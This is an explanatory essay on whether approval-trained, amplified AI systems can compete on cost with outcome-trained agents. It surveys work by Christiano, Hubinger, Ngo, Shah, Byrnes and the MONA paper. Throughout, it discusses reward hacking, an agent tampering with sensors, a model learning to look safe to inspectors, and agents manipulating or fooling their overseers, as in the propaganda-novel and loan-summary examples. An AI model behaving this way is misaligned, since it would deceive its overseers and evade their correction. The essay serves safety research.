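# Can AI systems built from many approved steps compete on cost with agents trained on outcomes?

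## What is being compared, and what counts as cost

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in a series of steps, such as searching the web, opening a document, running a calculation or drafting a paragraph. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But an agent can get a high score through behaviour its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Long tasks give the agent more opportunities for reward hacking and make it harder to notice.

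Since the mid-2010s, some AI safety researchers have proposed building capable systems that split work among many short calls to a model. An overseer (a person, a model or a team of both) would judge each step by whether it looked sensible at the time. Such a system should have fewer chances to carry out a plan that nobody understood. But it may also be slower, more expensive or worse at the job, and a developer who adopted it might then lose customers to one who did not.

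### One report, made in two ways

Suppose a company wants a report on the market for electric delivery vans, covering who makes them, what they cost, how fast demand is growing, and whether there is room for a newcomer. Say the work takes three hundred steps.

In the first design, a single outcome-trained agent does the whole task. During training it produces many reports, a grader scores each finished one, and the score reinforces everything the agent did along the way. An odd-looking search at step 12 gets credit if reports that include such searches tend to score well, even if nobody knows why it helps. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) presented an agent of this kind, which reads hundreds of sources and returns a report in 5 to 30 minutes. Its suggested uses include a competitive analysis of streaming platforms. OpenAI trained it "end-to-end", on whole tasks. According to OpenAI's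 *Deep Research System Card* (2025), another model graded its responses during training, using known answers where they existed and otherwise a rubric (a list of criteria for a good response).

"Outcome" here means the finished report, not what happens to the van company afterwards. The score sometimes also depends on how the agent did the work. *AgentJet* (2026), which describes a framework for training agents, includes a financial research agent that writes an outline, gathers evidence and then produces a report with numbered citations. Its reward combines four scores, then subtracts a full point if the agent used no tools or half a point if it used them only once or twice. This penalty stops the agent from skipping the research. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) likewise combines a rubric score for the final answer with small rewards for searching and for correct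 citation. The penalty and the small rewards follow fixed formulas, though, and no overseer considers whether a particular search was a good idea.

This report calls the second design an amplified approved system. One call divides the van question into parts: list the manufacturers, find each one's prices, estimate demand, check the figures, and write the sections. Separate calls handle the parts, each with only the material it needs. The overseer rates every step by how useful it looks in advance, without waiting to see how the report turns out. This rating, called approval, can be used to train the model or to decide whether a step goes through or is sent back. The odd search at step 12 is now kept only if the overseer can see why it would be useful.

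### Where the parts of the second design come from

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in December 2014 as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. In his example, an agent called Arthur has an overseer called Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano hoped that such an agent would fail gently. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do careless work but would not turn against anyone.

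Christiano acknowledged that the weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits how well Arthur can perform, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both. Even if Arthur is the better chess player, he plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good. To make Hugh stronger, Christiano suggested in *Learn policies or goals?* that the overseer judge actions with the help of another approval-directed agent. Then only the human and AI together need to be clever enough to evaluate what the first agent does.

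Approval needs a matching way of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning at step 12 favours the action with the largest expected value of

r₁₂ + γr₁₃ + γ²r₁₄ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training sets γ to zero. Only r₁₂ remains, and the agent has nothing to gain at step 12 from arranging a high score at step 280. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine this short horizon with ratings from an overseer who does look ahead. The agent can still learn long plans, but it learns them because the overseer thought well of their early moves.

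This method requires more than scoring each step. An ordinary agent may also receive a reward at every step, but it can still learn to set up later rewards because training passes them back to earlier steps. The overseer also can't wait to see whether the search at step 12 helped before rating it, because the rating would then depend on real outcomes, which Farquhar and colleagues rule out.

The other half of the design is amplification, which means combining many calls to a model to get better answers than one call gives. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described a person who receives a hard question, asks copies of a model a series of easier subquestions, and combines the replies into an answer. They then trained the model to predict that answer in a single call, a stage called distillation. With the improved model's help,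 the person can answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that searched through many possible moves and then trained its network to predict what the search would choose.

Distillation moves most of the cost of dividing the work into training. Without it, a system that divides the van report among hundreds of calls has to pay for those calls every time a client orders a report. Christiano and colleagues expected the distilled model to stop dividing the work altogether and solve problems in its own way. On their five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, training with amplification took about twice as much computation per question as training on correct answers, and modestly more training steps. These experiments tested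 dividing the work but not approval, since a hand-written program divided the questions and the model learned by imitating answers, without anyone rating its steps.

Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combined the two ideas in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) and called the result approval-based amplification. The model learns to produce whatever the person-plus-model team will rate highly, instead of imitating the team. Hubinger pointed out that this directly rewards a model for fooling the human. Myopic training removes the reward for schemes spread over many steps, but a single step that merely looks good can still earn a high rating.

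### Dividing the work and choosing the training signal

People often conflate these two halves, which has become more misleading as teams of agents have become common. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as an orchestrator, a coordinating model, that creates subagents as the task requires, runs them in parallel and merges their results. *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a research system, allows its orchestrator 1,200 turns and each of up to 16 subagents 200. From the outside, such a system looks very much like amplification.

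But a team can consist entirely of outcome-trained models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 has an orchestrator that directs up to 100 subagents over as many as 1,500 steps. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the company trained it by reinforcement learning. The reward combined performance with two auxiliary terms, one for parallel work and one for finishing, whose weights changed during training. It did not include an overseer's advance judgment of each step. *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025) trains a single research agent by reinforcement learning and notes that such agents can serve as specialists in larger teams.

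One experiment comes close to changing how the work is divided without changing the training signal. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained the same small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in two arrangements, with rewards from the same rubric generator. The model scored 41.0 overall on a test of research reports when it worked as one agent that alternated between reasoning and using tools. It scored 47.2 in a multi-agent workflow, above the 45.0 listed for Anthropic's Claude Research. So dividing the work can improve a report, at least with a model of that size. The experiment did not test whether approval would have trained the team as well as the rubric did.

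Conversely, approval can be used without a team of models. Farquhar and colleagues trained individual language-model agents on approval; in one test, a single model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. Steven Byrnes, in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026), rejects iterated amplification as a dead end but tries to rescue the idea of approval from it.

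| | Trained on outcomes | Trained on approval |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does the whole task | OpenAI's deep research | The two-step agents of Farquhar and colleagues |
| Many calls or agents share the task | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 | Approval-based amplification, as Hubinger proposed it |

The full design belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. Kimi K2.5 is good evidence that large teams of agents can work, but it provides hardly any evidence about what would have happened if Moonshot AI had trained the same team on approval.

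### Five costs and a tax

A fair comparison has to keep several costs apart, because a design can do well on one and badly on another.

Training compute is the computation used to produce the model. Compute per task is the computation then used for each van report. The outcome-trained agent also uses a lot of compute per task. OpenAI called deep research "very compute intensive" at its launch and limited even its top subscribers to 100 queries a month.

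Latency, the time from order to delivery, is a separate cost from computation, because more computation doesn't always mean a longer wait. Christiano and colleagues doubled the computation per question without increasing training time, by preparing the answers on a second machine in parallel. Some of the work on the van report could also run in parallel. Twenty calls can look up twenty manufacturers at once, but the call that compares their prices has to wait for all of them, and so does the overseer who checks the comparison.

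The overseer's time also counts as a cost. If a person spent thirty seconds on each of the three hundred steps, reviewing them would take two and a half hours, while deep research would take half an hour at most to produce the whole report. Byrnes thinks that advanced systems would need billions or trillions of such judgements, far more than anyone could hire people to make. Christiano never expected a person to rate every action. In one version of his proposal, the operator reviews a small random share of the actions, and the agent learns to act as though any of them might be reviewed. Most designs would also train a model to judge steps in the person's place, which replaces wages with computation but adds the risk that the model's judgements drift away from the person's.

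The last cost is lost quality, which is the hardest to measure. Overseers can approve only what they understand. Byrnes gives the example of an AI inventing new nanotechnology, which might consider an approach described in terms its human supervisor doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their own method, which keeps an agent from learning harmful strategies beyond human understanding, also keeps it from learning brilliant ones.

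Researchers call the total an alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra cost of making a system aligned (roughly, making it do what its designers intend) relative to an unaligned alternative. That cost can be extra developer time, extra compute or lower performance. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, later counted delay before release as a separate tax. The tax ranges from zero, where nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum at which the aligned system would be useless. Because the tax is relative, it can rise when the alternative improves, even if the aligned system stays the same.

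Hubinger instead asked when a method is competitive, and distinguished two kinds of competitiveness. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it to train a system without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A method that doubles the cost of training could still give clients excellent van reports in ten minutes, while a system that is cheap to train could take all day over each report. Hubinger's definition also allows some extra cost, since a developer who is well ahead can afford a cost that would make a developer with no lead fall behind.

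### Where opinions divide

Christiano and others who favour the design think amplified systems built from approved steps can roughly keep up with outcome-trained agents, because distillation produces a model that costs about as much to run as any other. A second group thinks outcome-trained agents will stay ahead, because training directly for results produces better methods than people can design or recognize. A third group expects the safer design to perform somewhat worse but thinks this is worth accepting once the risks are large enough.

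The people who hold these positions qualify them. Cotra's summary treats equal running costs as a reasonable hope but leaves the cost of training open. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, the product's leaders, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, argue for training on outcomes by comparing it with "glue together" systems, whose parts nobody trained for the whole task. Their objection applies to one way of dividing work, but not to the way Kimi K2.5 does it. Farquhar and colleagues want their method ready for systems with strongly superhuman abilities. They do not recommend it for present systems, whose risks they considered limited when they wrote in 2025.

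The camps disagree on four questions. How much compute and time do many checked calls add? Can hard tasks be split into parts that an overseer can approve one at a time? Can training on approval find the good strategies that training on outcomes finds? And if the safer design costs more or performs worse, would developers keep it while their rivals did better without it?

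## The case that amplified systems can keep up

Christiano's case starts with a benchmark for safe systems, a powerful and probably unsafe design that he described in detail in March 2018. He reasoned that the further a safe system fell short of this benchmark, the more pressure everyone would feel to give up on safety and risk using the unsafe design.

### The planner to beat

The rival is a planner modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Its three parts learn at the same time. The first predicts what the AI will observe after a given series of actions. The second predicts how highly people would score that series and its predicted results. It learns from scores that people gave to the most promising examples. The third chooses actions by searching many possible series for the ones with the highest predicted scores.

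Christiano found it plausible that such a planner, with powerful enough networks, would outcompete people by a wide margin. He also expected it to go wrong, because as it improved, people would stop understanding why it took each action and could judge only whether the results looked good. The planner could make results look good by improving the world or by tampering with the sensors, and he thought tampering would often be easier.

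His safe version uses amplification in training and adds worst-case training, which is meant to rule out rare but disastrous behaviour. He thought it could come close to the planner's performance if predictions trained by amplification were at least as good as the planner's, worst-case training did not reduce average performance, and amplification added little to the cost of training.

That same spring, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He said he was aiming for an overhead that shrinks towards zero, as a share of the total cost, as the AI becomes more complex. If the overhead grew with the square root of the ordinary cost, for example, an AI that cost 10,000 units to train would need 100 more, or 1%, and one that cost a million would need 1,000 more, or 0.1%. A constant overhead of one or ten times the unsafe system's cost would have made him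 pessimistic, and evidence for it could have won the prize. If the overhead grew faster than the unsafe system's cost, he would have considered the approach doomed.

That standard is demanding. The toy problems of Christiano and colleagues took twice the ordinary computation, so the ratio of extra to ordinary computation was one. It would be bad news if the ratio stayed at one in large systems. But the standard concerns how the ratio changes as systems grow, and toy problems provide little evidence about that.

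### Why the slow system is the teacher

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019) describes AlphaGo Zero as a working example of the loop of amplification and distillation. AlphaGo Zero's network guides a search that runs for 1,600 steps before each move, and the network learns to predict the results of that search. A better network makes the next search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better results to learn from.

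Amplification replaces the search with a team. In an example from OpenAI, a person has to defend servers and routers against attack. The person can ask about attacks on the servers, then on the routers, and then how the two might interact. A person must be able to do the smallest subtasks unaided, such as judging whether one line in a log file is suspicious.

The team would be slow and expensive as a product, but as a teacher it has to answer only the training questions. It also needs to be only somewhat better than its student, because each round starts with a better student and therefore a better team. Christiano expected these rounds to run alongside ordinary training without making it take longer.

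The loop also supports Christiano's case for approval, because it makes the agent less limited by what its overseer understands. The overseer is now the whole team, which should be stronger than the single model it rates, and a model loses little by deferring to a stronger overseer about what will work in the long run. Christiano accepted that approval might be too limiting on its own, so his case for it depends on amplification working.

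### What distillation saves

A small calculation shows why distillation matters so much to the economics. Suppose a question about the market for delivery vans divides into five sub-questions, each of those divides into five more, and so on for four levels. With one call for each question in the tree, a single answer takes

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 calls.

Suppose the company selling these answers distils the system in four rounds. In the first round, it answers 100,000 training questions, using six calls for each: five for the sub-questions, and one to divide the question and combine the replies. It then trains the model to give the combined answer in one call, so one call does the work of a tree one level deep. The second round also uses six calls per question, but each sub-question goes to the improved model, so the result matches a tree two levels deep. After four rounds, one call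 does the work of all 781, if nothing is lost in training. The four rounds take 4 × 100,000 × 6 = 2.4 million calls. Each later answer saves 780 calls, so the company recovers the cost of the 2.4 million calls after about 3,100 answers.

If the company ran the full tree on 100,000 questions and trained the model on the results, it would need 78.1 million calls, more than thirty times as many as working in rounds. The advantage of rounds grows with depth, because each extra level makes the tree about five times larger but adds only one round of training.

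| Levels in the tree | Calls per answer without distillation | Calls to produce the training answers | Answers needed to recover them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 600,000 | 120,000 |
| 2 | 31 | 1.2 million | 40,000 |
| 3 | 156 | 1.8 million | about 11,600 |
| 4 | 781 | 2.4 million | about 3,100 |
| 5 | 3,906 | 3.0 million | about 770 |

These numbers help explain why Christiano could hope for a small overhead even though amplification looks wasteful. A popular product might answer 3,100 questions in minutes.

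### What the calculation leaves out

The 2.4 million calls only produce the answers. The company must also run gradient training on 400,000 examples, adjusting the model's weights to fit them. 100,000 questions per round may also be far too few. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers a related use of distillation, in which a weak but trusted model learns to imitate a strong one that its developers suspect is misaligned. Keeping the strong model's abilities could take a huge number of demonstrations, though Redwood Research still counts distillation's low cost in its favour. With ten million questions per round, the van company would need 240 million calls and would save that many after answering about 308,000 questions, which is a lot for a specialist service but not for a widely used one.

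Errors are a bigger problem. Suppose the model in each round copies its teacher correctly 99% of the time, and one wrong sub-answer out of five is enough to spoil the combined answer. The first round's model is right 99% of the time. The second learns from a team that needs all five sub-answers to be correct, so it is right about 94% of the time. The third is right 73% of the time, and the fourth 21%. This example is harsh, since real teams can check their work and many errors do no harm, but it shows that a model can copy almost perfectly in every round and still end up unreliable.

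AlphaGo Zero has a safeguard against this kind of drift, as the commenter Charlie Steiner pointed out under Christiano's post. Each game of Go ends with a winner, and training on that result corrects the network's guesses. A model that answers questions about the van market and learns only from its own team has no comparable check. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded than amplification in general and more likely to be stable. An outcome-trained agent has a similar advantage wherever its grader has the right answer.

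The overseer's labour is another cost. If a person spent one minute dividing each of the 400,000 training questions, the work would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three years for one full-time employee. Hubinger notes that the model could often divide the questions instead, especially when it was confident. If a person handled one question in a hundred, the total would fall to 67 hours, but most of the training would then depend on the model's own divisions.

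These figures assume that the model imitates the team's answers, but Christiano preferred to train it on the team's approval. If the model offered four answers to each question, and each took one call to write and six for the team to rate, training would take 11.2 million calls. The company would save that many calls after about 14,400 answers. Under these assumptions, approval takes more calls than imitation, though they might be worthwhile if the model learned to give better answers than the team could write.

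Even if an amplified system makes up for the compute spent on a tree, it still has to compete with an outcome-trained agent, which never needed one. But that agent has to practise, which also takes compute. If it made six attempts at each of 400,000 questions, with one call per attempt, it would also use 2.4 million calls. So the number of calls doesn't clearly favour either design, and the comparison depends more on how much a model learns from each call.

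### Hubinger's verdicts

Hubinger considered how much systems could learn from various training signals, and most of his conclusions were conditional. He first noted that training an agent by reinforcement learning in a complicated environment could cost far more than ordinary language modelling, because it requires constantly collecting fresh data from the agent's own behaviour and the agent learns little from each attempt. The extra cost wouldn't matter, though, if nothing powerful could be built without reinforcement learning. Developers have since avoided some of this expense by training a language model first and applying reinforcement learning afterwards, which makes outcome-trained agents stronger competitors than they looked in 2020.

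He thought training by imitative amplification, in which the model copies the team, would probably be competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. Writing a market report is highly cognitive work, as is most of what people now ask language-model agents to do. The method would also need a safety check, in which the team inspects the model for deceptive or catastrophic tendencies. If training tended to produce models too opaque to pass this check, the method could be uncompetitive even with cheap training data.

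Developers could train the model directly to pass the check. Hubinger thought this might make success much more likely but would give the overseer more work. It could also teach the model to look safe to the inspector without being safe. Hubinger also noticed that the distilled model has to compress what the team does to be competitive, but a model that compresses very well might become stronger than the team that made it. The team would then be inspecting something more capable than itself.

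How well the finished system performs depends on what imitation leads to in the long run. If the loop ran forever with perfect copying, the model would behave like an enormous tree of people, each consulting others before answering. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger judged that imitative amplification would be performance-competitive if suitably trained people could always break a task they couldn't solve into easier ones. Imitative amplification would not be competitive if some important tasks need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce.

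Approval-based amplification has larger possible gains and losses than imitation. People usually find it easier to recognize good work than to produce it, so a model might learn more per question from ratings than from examples. Hubinger was cautious about this because a powerful language model could also provide a rich signal for imitation, by measuring how closely an answer matched the team's. Approval could also lead a model to ideas that no person would have had, and the system might then outperform one trained by imitation.

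But the same freedom lets it find bad ideas that sound convincing. Developers would notice and could correct ideas that failed quickly in practice, but Hubinger warned that if the ideas took years to fail, approval-based amplification could look more competitive at first than it was. This matters for any comparison based on short tests, including a client's first impression of a report on vans. The client can spot a wrong price in minutes but may need years to discover that the forecast was bad.

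### Whether safe distillation would be too weak

The most direct challenge to Christiano's economic argument came from Ofer, a commenter on his post, who argued that a distillation step restricted enough to be safe would produce a weaker model. The known ways of making the step safe were adversarial training (searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour and training against them), verification, and tools for seeing inside a network. Each limits which models a developer can accept or how freely training can search for them.

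Ofer's objection is hard to escape because a rival can use the same loop. The rival can divide questions and combine answers as Christiano proposed, but distil the results with the most powerful unrestricted method available instead of the safe one. It then gets the full benefit of amplification without the restrictions needed for safety. So even if amplification is an excellent way to build capable systems, the safe version could still lose to an unsafe one.

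Ofer supposed that OpenAI, with a budget of $10 million a year, could build an AI with general human abilities in some number of years, and estimated how much longer an aligned version built by amplification would take. He defined amplification narrowly, allowing only supervised learning (training on example answers) and whatever would make that learning safe. He gave a 3% chance that the aligned version would take at most 1.1 times as long, a 5% chance for at most twice as long, 30% for at most ten times and 60% for at most a hundred times. Taking even twice as long would use up most developers' lead.

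These were one person's guesses. Ofer also called amplification perhaps the most promising approach available, and doubted only that it could succeed without help from governments. Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the scheme, reached a similar view from the general principle that someone who optimizes for efficiency alone will usually get more of it than someone who also optimizes for safety. But Dai wondered whether to defer to Christiano, whose optimism came from a more detailed picture of the problem.

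Christiano replied that he normally put the chance that "we'd be fine without any kind of coordination" at about 50%. Dai asked exactly which risks the number covered, since it could include anything from misaligned AI to every threat to human survival. Ofer quoted an earlier, more specific estimate from a 2017 post, in which Christiano saw a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%, that his basic strategy could eventually train benign versions of the best agents produced by one major kind of reinforcement learning. Christiano had also written that all the ways to make distillation safe felt very difficult, but that he knew of no convincing deal-breaker.

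None of this rebuts Ofer's argument. Christiano thought the problem might be easy or so hard that only policy could help, and he saw a real chance that it was somewhere in between. He wanted people to work on it early partly to learn how hard it was, since failure would strengthen the case for coordination. Dai doubted that early work would settle much, because if a method made little progress, nobody could tell whether the goal was impossible, the method was wrong or the researchers had started too soon, and optimists would stay optimistic until it was too late.

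The strength of the objection depends on how much the safety restrictions limit the system. A check that rejects one model in a thousand is a small burden, but one that rules out every network complex enough to be useful would leave the system unable to compete. Christiano's second condition, that worst-case training should not harm average performance, amounts to an assumption that the burden is near the low end. The worked example doesn't test that assumption, because it treats distillation as ordinary training with no safety restrictions.

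### Small pieces, large pieces and search

Dai had raised a related point in the discussion of Christiano's prize in 2018. People often solve problems through insights that come after long thought, and they can't explain how they reached them, so they can't divide the process into steps for a team of models. Reinforcement learning doesn't need an explanation, because it can develop rules of thumb through practice. Dai asked how amplification could compete on such problems.

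Christiano replied that if reinforcement learning can learn to be creative, amplification starting from a small core of abilities can too. William Saunders, another participant, illustrated how with a search for a string of twenty 0s and 1s that passes some test. There are about a million candidates, too many to try each time. The system starts with much shorter strings, and distillation teaches the model which beginnings rarely lead to a solution. When the system moves on to longer strings, it uses what the model has learned to skip those beginnings, and the next round of distillation teaches the model to skip more.

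Dai objected that the team can't access what the model has learned, so the team can't apply that knowledge to a larger problem. Saunders suggested having the model also estimate, at each branch, how likely a search from there is to succeed. The model wouldn't have to explain its estimates, and the team could explore the most promising branches first. This wouldn't help in the worst case, but it would reduce the average amount of searching. Christiano was content for amplification to fail on any task that reinforcement learning couldn't solve either.

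This gives a plausible account of how many small calls could build up the kind of intuition that an outcome-trained agent gets from practice. It also brings the safety problem back, this time inside the amplification step. As Christiano acknowledged, the team could match reinforcement learning simply by running the same search there. The difficulty is doing so without finding harmful solutions that happen to pass the test.

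Dai then considered the size of the pieces. Christiano's scheme could use small pieces, each simple enough to be trusted, or larger ones that let a person apply skills they can't put into words. A translator working on whole passages, for example, uses a feel for both languages that would be lost if separate people each handled a few words. But larger pieces also make it easier for a person, or a model trained to imitate one, to be manipulated or to make mistakes that nobody can trace. Dai concluded that the scheme could be aligned if it divided tasks finely enough, or match the best available performance if it didn't, but not both. A competitor using Christiano's method with larger pieces would therefore outperform the aligned version.

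Christiano answered by limiting what he had promised. He was trying to match reinforcement learning, with or without an AlphaZero-style search, so the safe alternative should do nearly as well wherever a developer would have used it. Making other ways of increasing an AI's power safe, such as copying abilities that people can't explain, was a separate problem. He saw human expertise as a useful source of data that might also contain something harmful, and thought anyone who learns from such a source has to deal with its particular dangers. He conceded that the usual summary of his aim, alignment together with state-of-the-art performance, was slightly misleading.

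That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but it leaves a large gap as a forecast of competition, because developers don't have to choose between copying people and reinforcement learning. The agents that now lead the market learned first from a vast amount of human writing, including much expertise that the writers could never have broken into steps, and then from practice on whole tasks. Christiano later described a wider goal of competing with all of reinforcement learning and with deep learning more broadly, and he thought imitation could plausibly turn out to be the main route to powerful AI. His three conditions would then have to hold against a stronger rival than the planner he wrote them for.

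## The case that outcome-trained agents stay ahead

Even if amplification turned out to be cheap, training on approval could still produce a weaker agent. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued this in his 2020 *Arguments against myopic training*, which Farquhar and colleagues cite as a view contrary to their own. Ngo thought amplification was an important line of research, and his main objection was to training on approval. He couldn't see why anyone who had built a strong overseer would have it approve single steps when it could score results.

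### An email and its reply

Ngo's example is an agent that sends an email. In the van report, this could be an email asking a manufacturer what fifty vans would cost. Under myopic training, the overseer has to decide immediately how good the email is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can give it a reward of zero without judging it. If the manufacturer sends a price list two days later, the overseer rewards the agent then, and training assigns some of the credit to the email.

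Researchers call this credit assignment, and it works even when nobody can say why the email succeeded. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that preceded AlphaGo Zero, learned partly through a crude form of it. According to the web explainer *AlphaGo*, the program played against earlier versions of itself, and training made every move in a won game more likely and every move in a lost game less likely. This rewards some blunders and punishes some good moves, but these training errors tend to cancel out over many games. After this training, the network won 80% of its games against the version that had only learned to predict human moves.

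Suppose the van agent can write either a long, courteous email or a two-line one. The long one gets prices 20% of the time and the short one 30%, but the overseer firmly believes that courtesy works better. After a few hundred emails, an agent trained on replies would probably learn that the short one works better. Training on the overseer's approval would instead teach the agent to write the long one, and more training would make it do so more reliably.

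Ngo concluded that an overseer who gives approval has to predict every method it wants the agent to learn. It would need to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin, whereas an overseer who scores results only has to recognize good ones. For example, AlphaGo's developers needed only a simple program to check who had won. Ngo thought the work would have taken years or decades longer if they had first needed to understand the advantages of each move.

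Farquhar and colleagues defend approval but agree with much of this. They write that reinforcement learning normally gets most of its power from crediting an action with the later rewards it makes possible, which their method stops it from doing.

An overseer who inspects a single step also has less information about the project than the agent does. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, imagines an AI that is designing an airplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The question might be excellent, but the agent optimizes only for how it will look to the overseer. To teach the agent to ask useful questions, the overseer must be able to distinguish this one from a thousand or a million similar questions that wouldn't help the project. Byrnes thinks this could take nearly as much work as redoing the project up to that point.

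Steps that gather information are even harder to judge, because their value depends on what the agent doesn't know. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI asks to buy a laser safety standard for $225 because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The overseer can't tell whether the AI is really unsure or has learned that such requests look diligent. If the document's cost counted against the final score, an outcome-trained agent would have a reason to buy it only when it helped.

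Byrnes suspected that the resulting alignment tax could be so high that the AI would never do anything significant. But he was thinking of future systems that learn somewhat like a human brain, and warned that his conclusions might not apply to language models. He also thought the tax might be zero or even negative for the AI systems of the time.

### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, later senior author on *MONA*, answered Ngo's objections in turn, starting with the burden of prediction. He argued that someone has to predict the long-term effects of an action, because nobody can wait a hundred years to find out whether it was good. He thought the overseer should do this, perhaps with the agent's help, because developers can't yet trust an agent to choose actions for the reasons they would want. Christiano had similarly argued that training an agent to plan forty years ahead could work only if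 the reward reflected the overseer's expectations.

Ngo accepted this for plans that take years or decades. But he expected the important consequences of many actions to appear within minutes, as when an agent takes a wrong turn and has to go back. He also expected most training to take place in simulations, where running a task to the end is inexpensive. After releasing an agent, developers could still reward it for something it had done a week or a month earlier.

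The van report falls between these cases. The agent can finish it in half an hour, so a grader can score it almost immediately. But the grader doesn't know whether the client will make money from vans, so outcome training also relies on a prediction. The grader predicts at step 300, after reading the whole report, while an overseer approving steps has to predict at step 12. Shah's reply shows that developers can't avoid prediction, but not that they should require it that early.

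Shah's next reply concerned the claim that approval offers nothing that a reward couldn't. Ngo had pointed out that any system of approval can be converted into an ordinary reward that favours the same behaviour:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Here M(s, a) is the overseer's approval of action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows. The last term is the highest approval for any action a′ in s′, and γ again sets the weight given to later rewards.

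Suppose the overseer rates the email at 0.6, but the manufacturer then refuses to give prices, and the best action left has an approval of only 0.2. With γ set to 1, the converted reward for sending the email is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Adding the 0.2 still to come gives 0.6 again, so the agent still values the email as the overseer did before the refusal.

Shah saw no reason to make this conversion. Approval has already assigned the credit, since the overseer has said directly how much the email is worth. The conversion undoes this, so the agent has to learn the same value again over several steps. Ngo agreed that the conversion would make training less efficient. He thought it would help only if the overseer also used the refusal to correct its original rating, and approval given in advance doesn't allow that.

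A rough calculation shows how many reports approval could save by rating each step directly. Suppose a van report's score is the sum of contributions from 300 steps, and that these vary by similar amounts. To learn from these scores whether a choice at step 12 helped, training has to average out the variation from the other 299 steps. This takes about 300 times as many reports as rating the step directly, if the error in each rating is about as large as one step's usual contribution. Approval therefore requires the agent to write far fewer reports, but it needs about the same number of judgements, because the overseer has to rate all 300 steps in every report.

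Practical reinforcement learning methods reduce this gap, for example by estimating how well a task is going before it ends. Ngo said he would consider approval more competitive if credit assignment over long tasks proved to be a major bottleneck. However, the calculation assumes the overseer's errors are random. If the overseer always prefers the courteous email, averaging more of its ratings won't correct the mistake, but counting replies will.

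Shah answered Ngo's demand for a more intelligent overseer by saying that amplification is meant to provide one. An agent trained by an amplified overseer could be better than any human at its work while remaining weaker than the overseer. It could also find strategies nobody had thought of, as long as the overseer would have come up with them if it had tried. Shah conceded that this argument fails once the agent overtakes its overseer. After that, he saw little reason to expect better behaviour from approval than from ordinary reinforcement learning.

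In a discussion with Wei Dai, Christiano explained why it is hard for the overseer to stay ahead of the agent. Some actions reliably work for reasons that are difficult to discover, and an agent can learn them through extensive training. An overseer that approves only what it understands must reject those actions until amplification has made it much more capable. By then, the agent could be ready for more sophisticated actions that the overseer still can't explain. Christiano hoped to solve this by ensuring that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, but he said the problem was far from simple.

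### Waiting for the results

An overseer could avoid much of the guesswork by letting the agent finish the task and then rating each action based on what happened, as Shah suggested. For example, the overseer would read the manufacturer's reply before rating the email. Each rating would still train only the action it applied to, so this could be considered a form of myopic training. Ngo called it "semi-myopia" and agreed that it would recover some of the lost performance.

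But it would also bring back an incentive that myopic training is supposed to remove. Suppose the van agent looks for sources at step 12 that all repeat one optimistic forecast, and leaves out the doubtful ones at step 90. By step 300 the report looks consistent. An overseer who admires the report and then goes back to rate the earlier steps will approve of both choices because they led to it. As Ngo pointed out, this reinforces the whole chain of manipulation just as a high final reward would. The overseer is doing the credit assignment that the training algorithm would otherwise do. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, reward hacking returned when approval depended on how the task turned out.

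Ngo then argued that an overseer that refuses to look at results may not be safe either. He imagined an agent that writes bestselling novels one paragraph at a time and plans to fill a later one with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict how the novel will continue. If it predicts the propaganda in enough detail, the propaganda could influence it to reward the opening paragraph. It can't mark the novel down just for containing propaganda, because the propaganda might be part of what makes the book sell.

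The overseer could make vaguer predictions, but then it would be less useful as a teacher. An agent building a rocket may need to make a particular kind of bolt months before anyone uses it, and an overseer that can't foresee that need won't reward making the bolt. Ngo thought engineering usually depends on exact details more than persuasion does, so he doubted that an overseer's predictions could be good enough to teach rocket-building but too poor to expose the overseer to manipulation.

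This is the most speculative part of Ngo's case. It assumes that an overseer who predicts a persuasive passage will be persuaded by it, although people can often describe an argument accurately without believing it. Farquhar and colleagues describe a related danger that doesn't require the overseer to be persuaded. In one of their test tasks, an agent summarizes a loan application and should leave out the applicant's nationality. An overseer might ask a prediction market how useful a summary will be. Traders who noticed a hidden clue to the nationality could correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without learning why it was useful.

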